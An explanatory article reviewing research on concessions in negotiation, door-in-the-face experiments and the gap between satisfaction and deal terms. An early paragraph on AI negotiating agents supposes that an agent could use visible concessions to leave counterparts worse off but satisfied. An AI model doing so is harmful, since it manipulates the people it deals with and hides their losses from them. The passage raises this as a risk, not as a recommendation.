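# Concessions in Negotiation and the Gap Between Satisfaction and Outcome

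## What a concession is and how a deal is measured

In a negotiation, parties whose interests partly conflict look for terms that each prefers to no deal. Most negotiations proceed through concessions, which are moves from one's earlier demand towards the other side's position. For example, a landlord who asked for 1,200 a month and now asks for 1,100 has conceded 100. Psychologists and economists have run bargaining experiments since at least the 1960s, and have found that people often feel better about a deal when the other side has visibly given ground, even if they would have got better terms from an opponent who never moved.

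The pattern matters more now that companies let software negotiate for them. In 2022, Walmart began renegotiating supplier contracts through an autonomous platform built by Pactum (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). Such an agent negotiates for a person or organisation, called the principal, with a person on the other side, called the counterpart. If visible concessions please people more than good terms do, the agent could systematically leave its counterparts worse off but satisfied, so few would complain.

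Agreeing to a deal, being satisfied with it and getting good terms from it are different things. A person can agree to a deal and resent it, or be delighted with one whose terms are bad.

### Who gets what

A party's reservation price is the worst price at which that party prefers a deal to no deal. It depends on the party's alternatives. A seller with a firm offer of 6,000 from someone else, for example, has no reason to take less. The bargaining range is the distance between the two parties' reservation prices. In the MIT course sheet *More Terms in Negotiation*, Rowe adds that this range can be negative, in which case the parties will not settle unless at least one reservation price changes.

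Suppose a seller would accept 6,000 for a used car and a buyer would pay up to 10,000. Any price inside this 4,000 range leaves both of them better off than walking away, so the price only affects how they divide the 4,000, which is called the surplus. A party's surplus share is the fraction of the surplus it captures. At a price *p*, the buyer's share is (10,000 − *p*) / 4,000 and the seller's is (*p* − 6,000) / 4,000.

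The sale might go two ways. In deal A, the seller asks 7,500 and keeps to that price. In deal B, the seller opens at 11,000 and comes down in steps to 8,500.

| | Opening offer | Final price | Seller's retreat | Buyer keeps | Buyer's surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal A | 7,500 | 7,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 62.5% |
| Deal B | 11,000 | 8,500 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 37.5% |

The buyer in deal A is better off, with the same car and 1,000 more in the bank. Determining which buyer is happier requires evidence, because only the buyer in deal B watched the seller come down by 2,500.

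The first 1,000 of that retreat, from 11,000 to 10,000, cost the seller nothing, since this buyer would have refused any price above 10,000. The cost of the remaining 1,500 depends on the seller's goal, which the buyer can't tell from the sequence of offers. A seller who hoped for 9,500 and settled for 8,500 has given up 1,000. If the seller wanted 8,500 from the start, the whole retreat was an apparent concession, which is a retreat from a demand the negotiator never expected to get and costs little or nothing against the true goal.

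Negotiation teachers know that concessions are hard to judge. *Four Strategies for Making Concessions in Negotiation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, recommends labelling a concession and making clear that it gives up something of value, so that the other side recognizes it as real. This is sensible advice for an honest negotiator, but a seller who has given up nothing can make the same claims. The seller may benefit from them because, under the social rule of reciprocal concessions, people should concede to someone who has conceded to them.

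### What a high opening does

The opening offer, the first price either side names, works as an anchor, meaning that it pulls later estimates and offers towards it. In *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues pooled 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. They measured three outcomes separately: whether the parties reached a deal or an impasse, how much value each claimed in the deals that closed, and how the negotiators felt afterwards. Ambitious openings won much better terms than moderate ones for the person who made them (Hedges' *g* = 1.14, a difference measured in standard deviations). They also led to fewer deals (−0.42) and left recipients feeling worse (−0.40). In two further experiments with 2,121 people, Petrowsky and colleagues traced the impasses and the bad feeling to anger.

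So the buyer in deal B may not be the happier one. An opening of 11,000 is likely to annoy the buyer, and lowering the price has to make up for that annoyance before it can add any satisfaction. The pooled figures do not settle the matter because they compare high openings with moderate ones, whatever happened next. In deals A and B, one seller opens high and then comes down, while the other opens low and does not move.

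Impasses also affect the seller's average surplus. Deal B brings the seller a surplus of 2,500, compared with 1,500 from deal A. If every buyer accepts 7,500, opening at 11,000 earns the seller more on average only if it drives away fewer than two buyers in five. Researchers who look only at completed deals miss the buyers who left and lost their whole share of the surplus.

### How researchers measure satisfaction

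The terms of a deal are easy to score in a laboratory because the experimenter assigns the reservation prices. In *What makes negotiators happy?* (Novemsky and Schweitzer, 2004), students bargained over a used truck. Each buyer could get another truck for $5,500 and each seller could sell to another customer for $3,500, which left a surplus of $2,000 to divide. The average price was $4,746, so the buyers got about 38% of the surplus, almost exactly the share in deal B.

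The simplest way to measure satisfaction is to ask. Novemsky and Schweitzer asked negotiators how satisfied they were with the outcome and with the process, each on an 11-point scale from extremely unsatisfied to extremely satisfied. They added the two answers because people who were satisfied with one tended to be satisfied with the other. When they repeated the exercise with a new group, the price did not significantly predict buyers' satisfaction, but it predicted sellers' satisfaction somewhat better.

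A buyer knows the price but rarely knows the lowest price the seller would have taken, or what other buyers paid for the same thing. Without at least one of those numbers, it is hard to tell whether 8,500 is a good or bad price.

A single question about satisfaction also doesn't show what people are satisfied with. The standard questionnaire for measuring this is the Subjective Value Inventory, which Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) introduced in *What do people value when they negotiate?*. Subjective value is their term for how negotiators feel about the terms, themselves, the process and the relationship after a negotiation.

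The questionnaire began with a survey of 103 people (students, members of the public recruited around Boston, and union and management negotiators), who each recalled one business and one personal negotiation and listed everything that had mattered to them. Their answers fell into 20 categories, from money to saving face to religious principle. Half of the participants listed nothing about the objective terms of the deal. Those who did rated the terms no more important than the other things they listed. In business negotiations, the terms averaged 5.38 out of 7 and the rest averaged 5.31.

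Next, 15 negotiation professionals sorted 40 cards, two for each category, into piles that made sense to them. A cluster analysis of the piles produced four groups. Curhan and colleagues then wrote 66 questions, used the answers of 141 business students to pick the best four for each group, and checked those 16 questions on another 272 students. Respondents answer each question on a seven-point scale.

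Finally, the researchers tried the questionnaire on 104 business students who had just negotiated a fictional transfer of recycling equipment. The exercise had several issues, each worth a set number of points, so the researchers could compare the students' feelings with their results.

| Feelings about | What the questions ask, for example | Correlation with points earned |
|---|---|---|
| The instrumental outcome | How satisfied are you with your own outcome? Did you feel you "lost"? | .25 |
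| The self | Did you lose face? Do you feel more or less competent as a negotiator? | −.06 |
| The process | Did your counterpart listen to your concerns? Was the process fair? | .16 |
| The relationship | What impression did your counterpart make? Do you trust them? | .05 |
| All 16 questions | | .12 |

Only the first of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero, and it is small. At .25, it means the points account for about 6% of the variation in how people felt about their own results. The questions do seem to measure satisfaction, since the same outcome score correlated .83 with a separate question about satisfaction with the settlement, but that satisfaction tracks the points poorly. The truck buyers' satisfaction hardly followed the price either, even though a price alone is surely easier to judge than a deal with many issues.

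There is some evidence that the answers are useful. Weeks later, the same students rated their past counterparts as possible teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grade. Their subjective value scores predicted those ratings, with a standardised coefficient of .42, but the points they had earned did not (.05). The questionnaire relies on self-reports, which Curhan and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their work. They also used only business students to select and test the final 16 questions. Of the four parts, the questions about the self are the least consistent with one another. The process and relationship scores correlate at .83, so a study that finds a difference in one will usually find it in the other.

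Dividing the satisfaction score into parts is useful for studying concessions. When a seller comes down from 11,000, the buyer could conclude that the seller listened, and could also feel like a competent negotiator. Both would raise the total score, even if the final price was poor. When an experimenter reports that people were "more satisfied" with a conceding opponent, it helps to know which questions they answered differently.

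Researchers still use the inventory. *KODIS* (2025), a collection of dispute dialogues from several cultures, includes an eight-question version. Vaccaro and colleagues gave the inventory to people who had bargained with AI agents, and also had AI agents use it to rate one another. The two sets of ratings correlated at .54, so an AI agent's rating predicts a person's, but too roughly to be a good replacement.

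### Three forms of the satisfaction gap

A satisfaction gap exists when the difference in terms between deals does not explain why people are more satisfied with one than another, or when they are more satisfied with the deal that has worse terms. Its three forms require different evidence and have different consequences for the person who experiences them.

**Differences in satisfaction on equal terms.** In a third deal, C, the seller asks 8,500 and never moves, so the buyer pays the same price as the buyer in deal B. If the buyer in deal B is happier, the seller's concession, or something that came with it, has produced satisfaction without changing the terms. Novemsky and Schweitzer produced a similar gap after bargaining had ended. They let some truck buyers hear that another pair had settled at $5,500, and others that a pair had settled at $4,500. The first group was more satisfied (12.9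 against 11.8 on the summed scale) because their own deals looked better by comparison, although nobody's price had changed. A gap like this does not in itself make the buyer worse off, and the extra satisfaction could even be considered a benefit.

**Worse terms, higher satisfaction.** Here the buyer in deal B is happier than the buyer in deal A despite paying 1,000 more. This is a much stronger claim, because ranking the deals by satisfaction puts them in the wrong order, and a buyer who chose sellers by how the last deal felt would go back to the more expensive one. *Win-win in distributive negotiations* (Schaerer, Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2019) came close to showing this without any concession. The researchers asked 444 MBA students to sell a condominium, with a target price of $520,000 and a reservation price of $380,000, and told all of them that a buyer had offered $450,000. Sellers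 who were told to focus on their reservation price made an average counteroffer of about $510,000, compared with $521,000 in a control group given no such instruction. They were also more satisfied with the buyer's offer. But the exercise stopped at the counteroffer, so it shows that people asked for less while feeling better, and it is only an inference, though a fairly safe one, that their final terms would have been worse.

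**Worse terms that go unnoticed.** In this form, the buyer in deal B does not realise how the surplus was divided, and need not be any happier than the buyer in deal A. *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* reports three studies in which negotiators consistently underestimated the bargaining range and so, by implication, overestimated their own share of the surplus. This happens because overestimates of the range are more likely to be corrected. A buyer who thinks the seller's limit is 4,000 will make offers that the seller refuses, and will learn from the refusals. A buyer who thinks the limit is 8,000 will offer something near 8,000, and the seller, whose real limit is 6,000, has no reason to point out the error. If this second buyer closes deal B at 8,500, they will believe they took 1,500 of a 2,000 surplus, or 75%, when they actually took 1,500 of 4,000, or 37.5%.

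## Field experiments on asking for too much and then retreating

The best-known evidence on how people respond to a retreat comes from requests for favours. In the door-in-the-face technique, a requester asks for a large favour that the other person will refuse, then asks for the smaller one the requester wanted from the start. Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced the technique in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (1975) with three experiments on a university campus. They argued that it works because people feel they should answer one concession with another, but researchers have disputed that explanation ever since.

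### A trip to the zoo

Cialdini's assistants posed as staff of the county's juvenile detention centre. They stopped people on campus and asked them to work with young offenders as unpaid counsellors for two hours a week over at least two years. When people refused, the assistants asked them instead to chaperone a group of the offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. In the first experiment, 50% agreed, compared with 16.7% of people who heard only the zoo request.

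All three experiments made this comparison, and each added a further control group.

| Experiment | Large request, refusal, then zoo request | Added control | Zoo request only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% (heard about both jobs and could choose either) | 16.7% |
| 2 | 55.5% | 10.5% (a different person made the zoo request) | 31.5% |
| 3 | 54.1% | 33.3% (the first request was for a two-hour museum trip) | 33.3% |

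The added control in the first experiment tests the simplest explanation, that two hours sounds short to anyone who has just heard about two years. People in this group heard about both jobs, and only a quarter of them chose the zoo, so knowing about the larger job was not enough to produce the full effect.

In the second experiment, some people refused one assistant and then heard the zoo request from another. Like the main group, they had turned down a good cause, but the second assistant had not conceded anything. Very few agreed, so refusing one person does not by itself make people more helpful to the next.

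The third experiment tests whether persistence alone gets people to agree, since asking twice might wear them down or convince them that the need is real. The assistant asked 24 people to help with a museum trip and then, whatever their answer, with the zoo trip. Eight agreed to the museum trip, and seven of them also agreed to the zoo trip. Of the 16 who refused the museum trip, only one agreed to the zoo trip.

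These experiments were small. The third had 72 participants, 24 in each group, and its main result had a p-value of .091, above the usual threshold of .05. Even that figure seems to depend on pooling the two control groups, because a chi-square test of 13 people in 24 against 8 in 24 gives about .15. When the zoo request was made on its own, 16.7% of people agreed in the first experiment and 33.3% in the third, so the famous tripling of agreement is due in large part to unusually low agreement in one control group.

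### The duty to concede in return

Cialdini and colleagues drew on the sociologist Alvin Gouldner's work on reciprocity and on a laboratory bargaining study by Benton, Kelley and Liebling (1972). Their explanation has four steps:

1. The requester asks for something large and the other person refuses.
2. The requester asks for something smaller. The other person sees this as a concession, because the requester seems to have given up what they first wanted.
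3. Under the rule of reciprocal concessions, the other person feels a duty to concede in return.
4. The only possible answers are yes and no. Someone who has already said no can concede only by saying yes.

The second step relies on people mistaking the move from two years to a zoo trip for a real concession. Someone who realised that it wasn't one would have no reason to feel indebted. *The Door in the Face Technique*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, similarly suggests that the technique could become less effective over time if people detect it.

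The fourth step makes the rule more likely to pass a test that uses favours than one that uses haggling over a price. A car buyer who feels obliged by a seller's retreat can raise an offer by 50 and feel that the obligation has been met. Someone who faces a yes-or-no request can't agree to just part of it, so even a weak sense of duty might lead them to agree to the whole thing.

If the explanation is right, the technique should work only when the same person makes both requests, and a bigger retreat should produce more agreement. It should work about as well for a salesperson as for a charity, because both can retreat. It should also survive a delay, since people often return favours months or years later. The second zoo experiment supports the first prediction, but the evidence for the others is more mixed.

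### The replication in Cologne

FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only one replication of the 1975 paper. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the third zoo experiment at the University of Cologne for *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (2021). Their assistants approached 410 people (317 women and 93 men), nearly six times the original sample. Each assistant approached only people of their own sex who were walking alone, and never in the ten minutes before a class.

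After the retreat, 51.3% agreed to the zoo trip, according to excerpts from the paper on Hypothesis (2021), a site where readers annotate articles. By comparison, 29.6% agreed after first hearing a request of the same size, and 37.9% agreed after hearing only the zoo request. The difference between the retreat group and the zoo-only group was statistically significant (p = .034). Genschow and colleagues left out anyone who accepted the two-year job, which if anything makes the technique look weaker, because it removes the most willing people from the retreat group only.

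The effect is therefore real, at least for students who stop to talk to a stranger with a good cause. But it was smaller in Cologne, where making the larger request first raised agreement by 13 percentage points over the zoo request alone, compared with 21 in the original third experiment and 33 in the first.

Genschow and colleagues also took their results as support for reciprocity. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Genschow added that salespeople who use the technique are relying on sound science. Both conclusions go further than the experiment does. A control group that hears two equal requests can rule out persistence as the explanation, but it cannot show whether people agreed out of duty, out of guilt, or because the zoo trip now seemed short. The assistants in Cologne also weren't selling anything, so the experiment did not test the technique in sales.

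### How large the effect is, and when it appears

Meta-analysts, who pool the results of many experiments, have found a small average effect on agreement:

- Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the correlation between using the technique and getting a yes at .15, even under the best conditions.
- In 2012, Feeley, Anker and Aloe of the University at Buffalo found .126 across 78 comparisons from the technique's first 35 years.
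- The most recent estimate, in *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), is .14 across 89 comparisons.

If about half of people agree overall, a correlation of .14 means that roughly 57% agree when the technique is used and 43% when it isn't. The correlation was about .35 in the first zoo experiment and about .13 in the Cologne replication, so the replication is the better guide to the technique's usual effect.

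The effect also seems to need several conditions, which *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request* (Terrier, Joule and Marfaing, 2011) collects from earlier work, including two meta-analyses by O'Keefe and Hale. The same person has to make both requests, face to face and one after the other, for the same beneficiary and a prosocial cause. The face-to-face condition looks doubtful, because experimenters have since used the technique successfully by telephone and online.

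Delay mattered a great deal in at least one experiment. Cann, Sherman and Elkes (1975) telephoned people on behalf of a road safety organisation and asked them to stand on the pavement for two hours counting cars. When people refused, the caller asked them to hand out 15 leaflets to friends instead. Nearly 90% agreed if the second request came at once, compared with 62% of people who heard only about the leaflets. About half agreed if the caller rang back seven to ten days later. Feeley, Anker and Aloe likewise found that when more than a day separated the requests, people agreed no more often than in control groups. This is awkward for the reciprocity explanation, because we would expect a sense of obligation to last longer than a day.

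It is less certain whether the technique requires a prosocial cause. Dillard and colleagues concluded that it does. Feeley, Anker and Aloe found a reliable effect for prosocial requests, but could not show that it differed from the effect for other requests. Nor could they show that the effect depended on delay or on having a single beneficiary. Only the identity of the requester and the type of sample made a statistically significant difference. Ebster and Neumayr (2008) also used the technique successfully for a commercial request, selling home-made cheese.

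The technique can make people less likely to agree to a request they find objectionable. Magdalena Paska (2002) asked drivers in a supermarket car park to sign a petition against reserved parking for disabled people, and 37.5% signed. Among drivers who had first refused to collect signatures, only 12.5% signed. In a second experiment, about a third of students signed a petition against public support for the homeless when that was the only request, but none signed after refusing to join a protest. Paska reduced her requests by as much as any charity worker using the technique. Perhaps the first request gave people time to notice what they were being asked to support.

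The technique can also fail when the request serves a good cause. UT Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes three experiments with 710 participants and prosocial requests, such as a $10 donation. Abstract thinkers were less likely than concrete thinkers to agree to the smaller request after refusing the large one, although a high percentage of both groups agreed when asked directly. Erin Burgoon, one of the researchers, called the technique riskier than simply asking.

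The technique also increases agreement more when few people would have agreed to the smaller request on its own. This makes sense, since there is little to gain from manipulating people who were about to agree.

### Rival explanations

When a requester retreats, they give something up and the other person faces an easier request. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) tried to separate these two changes in *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*. Students phoned second-year students and asked them to volunteer at a mental health agency. One group heard the usual sequence, a request for a two-year commitment followed by one for a single two-hour session.

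Two other groups heard two requests of equal length, one for office work and one for counselling. Callers told one group that the second job was just as important to the programme but less advantageous to the caller, so the caller gave something up without making the student's task easier. They told the other group that the second job was equally important to the caller but easier for the student. Everyone who agreed then made an appointment with the programme's coordinator.

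| What changed in the second request | Number of students | Agreed | Kept the appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller job, and the caller retreated | 17 | 76.5% | 64.7% |
| Easier job only | 19 | 78.9% | 57.9% |
| Caller's sacrifice only | 20 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| No first request | 21 | 28.6% | 14.3% |

An easier job worked as well as the full technique, and the caller's sacrifice made no significant difference. Miller and colleagues attributed this to perceptual contrast, in which the second request seems easier because people compare it with the first.

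Their test has two problems, though. Callers told one group that the job was easy but didn't tell the control group, so the first group may have responded to that information rather than to any contrast. The sacrifice was also weak, since few people would feel indebted to a stranger for accepting a second choice that suits the stranger less well.

Contrast also does not easily explain the first two zoo experiments, in which hearing about the two-year job did not make people much more willing to visit the zoo. Miller and colleagues replied that people may need to consider and refuse the large request separately before it becomes a standard of comparison, and that both requests may have to come from the same person. With those conditions added, contrast fits the results but becomes hard to distinguish from reciprocity.

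A later experiment by Abrahams and Bell (1994) counts against it more directly. A confederate asked people for either 30 or 10 hours of help with an AIDS solidarity march, and then for sponsorship. Agreement to sponsor was 66.4% after a refusal and 25.9% without one, but the size of the first request made no difference.

Three other explanations focus on the refusal and give the retreat a smaller role. O'Keefe and Figgé (1997) proposed that turning down a worthy request makes people feel guilty and that agreeing to the next one relieves the guilt. Pendleton and Batson (1979) proposed a self-presentation explanation, that people worry the requester now thinks badly of them and agree to repair the impression. The social responsibility explanation is that the exchange reminds people of their own standard of helping those who deserve it.

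Guilt, social responsibility and self-presentation all explain why good causes matter, since few people feel bad about declining to buy a vacuum cleaner. Guilt also fades, which would explain why delay weakens the effect. The two-requester experiment is harder to explain by guilt or social responsibility, because helping the second assistant would have relieved the guilt or met the standard just as well. Self-presentation explains it better, because people have no need to impress an assistant they haven't refused.

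Terrier and colleagues tested the role of the refusal with 168 female students at the University of Provence, split into four groups of 42. An experimenter from a charity asked the control group only to help on one Saturday. The experimenter asked the other three groups to volunteer every weekend for at least a year, and then made the Saturday request. These three groups differed only in what the experimenter added to the first request. When the experimenter added nothing, 52.4% agreed to the Saturday, compared with 28.6% of the control group. When the experimenter expressed understanding that some people could not accept, 31.0% agreed, one person more than in the control group. When the experimenter said it was hard to understand why anyone would refuse, 73.8% agreed.

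The retreat was identical in all three groups, so a simple version of reciprocity predicts the same compliance rate in each. Terrier and colleagues also argue that social responsibility cannot be the whole explanation, because the charity's need was the same each time. They favour the explanation that people comply because they feel tension when they think their refusal is unacceptable. This tension could include both guilt and concern for their image.

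Part of this result might still be consistent with reciprocity, because a requester who expects refusals has less to lose by backing down, so the retreat looks less like a sacrifice. The 73.8% may have little to do with retreating, since nobody tested whether the same reproachful remark would have increased agreement to the Saturday request alone.

The self-presentation explanation predicts more agreement after a person refuses a moderate request than after they refuse an absurd one, because refusing a moderate request is harder to excuse and should do more damage to their image. Pendleton and Batson reported evidence for this, but Reeves, Baker, Boyd and Cialdini (1991) could not replicate it.

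The explanations can also be tested by asking people how they interpret these exchanges. In *The psychological reality of the door-in-the-face*, Tusing and Dillard (2000) had 78 people judge how relevant statements about helping and bargaining were to four door-in-the-face exchanges. Another 80 people compared an exchange with examples of helping and bargaining between friends and between strangers. Both groups saw the exchanges as helping. This is evidence against the reciprocal concessions explanation, but it isn't decisive, because people can follow a social rule without being able to name it.

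The best evidence on the other side concerns the size of the retreat. Fern, Monroe and Avila (1986) and O'Keefe and Hale (1998) had found that bigger retreats did not produce more agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people feel a duty to repay a concession. Feeley, Fico and colleagues reanalyzed the published experiments in *Is the Door-in-the-Face a Concession?* and found that bigger retreats did produce more agreement. In 25 comparisons where the reduction could be expressed as a percentage, its size correlated at .35 with the effect of the technique. In two further sets of 12 and 9 comparisons, where raters judged the size of the retreat, the correlations were .55 and .68.

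The two higher figures come from very few comparisons and include a correction for unreliable ratings. A large retreat also creates a large contrast, so the finding supports either explanation, but it counts against the idea that the refusal alone produces the effect.

No single explanation fits all the results, and more than one may be true. For negotiation, which explanation is right matters more than the average effect. If the technique works through guilt or a wish to look charitable, it should mostly fail in a sale, because a car buyer who rejects an opening price of 11,000 has broken no social norm and has little to feel guilty about. Contrast and reciprocity could still work there, because 8,500 looks low beside 11,000 and the seller seems to have made a concession. The evidence from favours slightly supports the explanations that would not carry over to sales, although the delay and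 Provence results conflict with the results on the size of the retreat.

### From agreement to action

Miller and colleagues found no sign that students who agreed after a retreat were more likely to miss their appointments, as people might if they felt pressured into saying yes. Of the 13 students who agreed after the full retreat, 11 kept their appointment, compared with 3 of the 6 who agreed to a single request. These numbers are too small to show that a retreat makes people more reliable, but they suggest that the students didn't agree just to end the telephone call.

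The pooled results are less encouraging for the requester. Across 39 comparisons, Feeley, Anker and Aloe found a correlation of only .052 between the technique and what people actually did, which was not statistically significant. According to the University at Buffalo's summary, the technique may get people to promise a donation but does not get them to follow through. The *50-Year review* covers 53 comparisons and finds a correlation of .08, which is significant but still small. It also finds that the effect on behaviour has grown over the years and is larger for requests for money than for volunteering.

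So some of the extra agreement doesn't seem to lead to action. This matters a lot to a charity that needs volunteers to show up on a Saturday. It may matter less in commerce, where a buyer who says yes usually signs or pays on the spot.

### Favours and deals

Asking for too much first made people more likely to agree to the zoo trip in Cialdini's experiments, whereas Petrowsky and colleagues found that ambitious opening offers in bargaining led to fewer deals. The results probably differ because Cialdini's assistants always retreated immediately to a modest request. A negotiator who opens high may come down slowly, or stop at a price the other side still dislikes.

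The experimenters also fixed the smaller request in advance. Someone who agreed to the zoo trip after a retreat gave up the same two hours as someone who agreed straight away, and neither received anything in exchange, so there was no surplus to divide or better offer to miss. The technique can therefore change how many people agree without changing what they agree to, and its success rate does not show whether a seller who retreats gets a higher price.

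The rate of agreement doesn't show whether people were pleased, since it counts reluctant and happy agreement the same way. If the guilt and self-presentation explanations are right, many of the people who agreed did so to relieve an unpleasant feeling.

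## Laboratory bargaining against an opponent who concedes

Bargaining experiments, unlike the door-in-the-face ones, let the terms change as well. To isolate the effect of a concession, researchers have an assistant or a computer program make planned offers while the participant, who often believes the opponent is another participant, bargains freely. The researchers can then compare how participants respond to opponents who concede in different ways, including the offers they make, the deals they reach and how they feel.

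### Holding out, holding firm and retreating

Cialdini and colleagues took part of their case for reciprocal concessions from an experiment of this kind. Benton, Kelley and Liebling (1972), in *Effects of extremity of offers and concession rate on the outcomes of bargaining*, had 278 undergraduates divide a sum of money with an opponent. The two sides could communicate only by exchanging demands, and the experimenters built in no obviously fair split for them to settle on. The opponent followed one of three strategies:

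- demand the largest possible share and never move;
- demand a share that gave the opponent a narrow win and never move;
- demand the largest possible share and, if the student refused, come down slowly to the narrow win.

The retreating opponent earned more money than either of the others. The students who faced it also felt more responsible for their outcomes and more satisfied with them.

People unsurprisingly preferred the retreating opponent to one who held out for everything. The comparison with the narrow-win opponent is more interesting because both were willing to settle on the same terms, like the sellers in deals C and B, who both end at 8,500. If students were happier with the retreating opponent at the same split, that is a satisfaction gap on equal terms. If they were happier even though the retreating opponent had taken more of the money, it is the stronger kind of gap.

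Failed deals could produce the same pattern without any gap between satisfaction and outcome. In most bargaining experiments, a pair that can't agree earns little or nothing, so its members are unlikely to be satisfied. MacMurray and Lawler (1986), in *Level-of-Aspiration Theory and Initial Stance in Bargaining*, write that consistent toughness led to failures to agree in Benton and colleagues' experiment. Suppose, for example, that 100 students face each opponent, each pair has 100 to divide, a narrow win earns 55, and a failed deal earns nothing.

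| Opponent | Students who settle when the opponent asks 70 | Students who settle when the opponent asks 55 | No deal | Opponent's average | Student's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds firm at 55 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 33 | 27 |
| Retreats, and some students accept early | 20 | 40 | 40 | 36 | 24 |
| Retreats, and more students agree | 0 | 80 | 20 | 44 | 36 |

The retreating opponent earns more than the firm one in both of the last two rows, so we can't tell from its earnings whether some students accepted early or more students agreed. Students who accept early get worse terms, so if they are also more satisfied, their satisfaction is misplaced. When more students agree, they are better off on average and have a good reason to be more satisfied, even if no individual deal feels any better.

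Comparing only the pairs that reached agreement, ideally on the same split, would help. Even that comparison would be flawed, because students who accept a firm opponent's demand may be more easygoing than the rest. The main result covers everyone who faced the conceding opponent, so it is weaker evidence for a satisfaction gap than it first appears.

The responsibility result suggests why a retreat might please people. A student who repeatedly refuses the retreating opponent sees the demand keep falling and can reasonably conclude that refusing worked, while a student facing a firm opponent can only accept or refuse. This would probably show up in the Subjective Value Inventory's questions about the self. The student did bring the demand down, but had no influence over where it stopped.

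Benton and colleagues also varied whether the students believed that one side or both had complete information. Those who thought only one side had it made more extreme offers early on. Time pressure sharply shifted the students' offers to the losing side of the scale, where they would take less than the opponent.

*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, a 1998 meta-analysis, found that high time pressure makes negotiators concede more and makes agreement more likely, but that these effects are weaker when the opponent is inflexible and tough. A negotiator who concedes slowly may therefore benefit from a deadline in two ways, because their demand may be modest by the time the other side is most ready to yield, and they may not look inflexible at that point.

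### What people give in return

The older level-of-aspiration theory (Siegel and Fouraker, 1960) implies that a negotiator should concede as little as possible, because people lower their goals when they meet a tough opponent, and people with lower goals concede more. The rule of reciprocal concessions predicts instead that people concede more to an opponent who concedes more.

Neither prediction holds in every study. In 1968, Komorita and Brenner found that bargainers yielded least to an opponent who opened at a fair price and held firm, a result unfavorable to the seller in deal A. In 1969, Pruitt and Drews found that people responded to concessions of any size with a standard concession of their own. *Determinants of bargaining behavior in a bilateral monopoly situation* (1972) likewise found no significant effect of the size of a seller's first concession.

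If people reciprocate concessions but pay little attention to their size, a seller does better by splitting a large concession into many small ones, since each may earn a concession in return. The seller also has a reason to open high, because someone who starts at a fair price has no room to make those concessions. Both incentives encourage the concession ritual, the expected sequence of high opening, refusal and gradual concession, which people follow even when both sides could foresee the settlement.

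MacMurray and Lawler tested the size and pattern of early concessions. They had 42 men and 42 women bargain over the price of iron ore, each as the buyer for a fictional nation. The buyer started at $5 a ton and the seller at $12, and the two exchanged written offers for up to 17 rounds. The participants thought someone in another room was playing the seller, but the offers followed a program. Over the first four rounds, the seller came down by a total of either $1 or $3, all in the first two rounds, all in the next two, or evenly across the four. After that, the seller matched whatever the buyer conceded.

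Buyers who faced the stingier seller eventually raised their offers by $2.99 a ton on average, compared with $2.48 for those who faced the more generous one. This supports Siegel and Fouraker. During the first four rounds, however, buyers raised their offers more when facing the generous seller ($1.76 against $1.11), as reciprocity would predict. MacMurray and Lawler suggest that a tough start can seem excessive, and that pressure to agree builds as the deadline approaches.

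The pattern of the seller's concessions mattered less. Sellers who conceded early and then stopped drew larger early concessions than sellers who followed the other two patterns ($1.71 against $1.30), but the gap had narrowed by the end ($2.85 against $2.69).

After the fourth round, MacMurray and Lawler also asked the buyers for their impressions of the seller. Sellers who gave ground and then stopped seemed firmer than the others (6.0 against 4.5) but less reasonable (4.5 against 5.4). The index of reasonableness also covered likability and trustworthiness. The more generous sellers seemed more reasonable than the stingy ones (5.8 against 5.1). Buyers' impressions of firmness predicted how much they conceded, but their impressions of reasonableness did not significantly predict this. So in this experiment, different behaviour won better terms and made a good impression, and a negotiator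 who wants both has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

Toughness can also end the negotiation without a deal. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, point out that a stingy negotiator both offers the other side less value and breaks the reciprocity norm. To separate these effects, the researchers had participants negotiate with an assistant who followed different patterns of concessions. Small concessions made impasses more likely because they offered less value, not because they broke the norm. Participants' anger and their belief that the assistant was unwilling to reach a deal both helped to explain the impasses.

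This is some evidence against the reciprocity explanation of why retreats work. If people cared strongly about the norm itself, breaking it should have driven them away even when the value on offer stayed the same.

### Reasons and credit

A seller who lowers the price by 1,000 may have given in to a skilled buyer, need the money by Friday, or know of a fault in the engine. Kwon and Weingart (2004), in *Unilateral concessions from the other party*, studied how people choose between such explanations for a concession. They varied when the other side conceded (immediately, gradually or after a delay) and whether it attributed the concession to the recipient's negotiating skill or to some outside constraint. Participants read a scenario in the first study and acted out the negotiation in the second.

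In the scenarios, the timing of a concession affected how satisfied people were with the outcome and the other party, and how much they thought the object was worth. Timing and the reason the other side gave together shaped what people believed about why the concession had happened, and those beliefs affected satisfaction. An explanation that doesn't fit the timing may fail to convince. For example, a buyer who has said almost nothing has little reason to believe a seller who drops the price at once and praises the buyer's skill.

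If an abrupt price cut makes a buyer suspect that something is wrong with a car, the buyer will be less happy with it at any price. Conceding more slowly could then please buyers partly because it protects their opinion of the car, and a buyer who thinks more highly of the car may also be willing to pay more for it.

These results call for some caution because the role-play reproduced only some of the findings from the scenarios. People who are negotiating may notice the timing of offers less than people reading a scenario do, because they are also planning their next offer and can't see the whole sequence laid out.

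In *Acknowledging the Other Side in Negotiation*, Ward, Disston and colleagues (2008) studied what happens when the person conceding gives the recipient credit for the concession. They recruited 39 students who strongly supported legalising marijuana. Each met an assistant posing as a student who opposed it. The experimenter told them that a polling firm would use their views in its recommendations to the state legislature only if the two agreed on a proposal.

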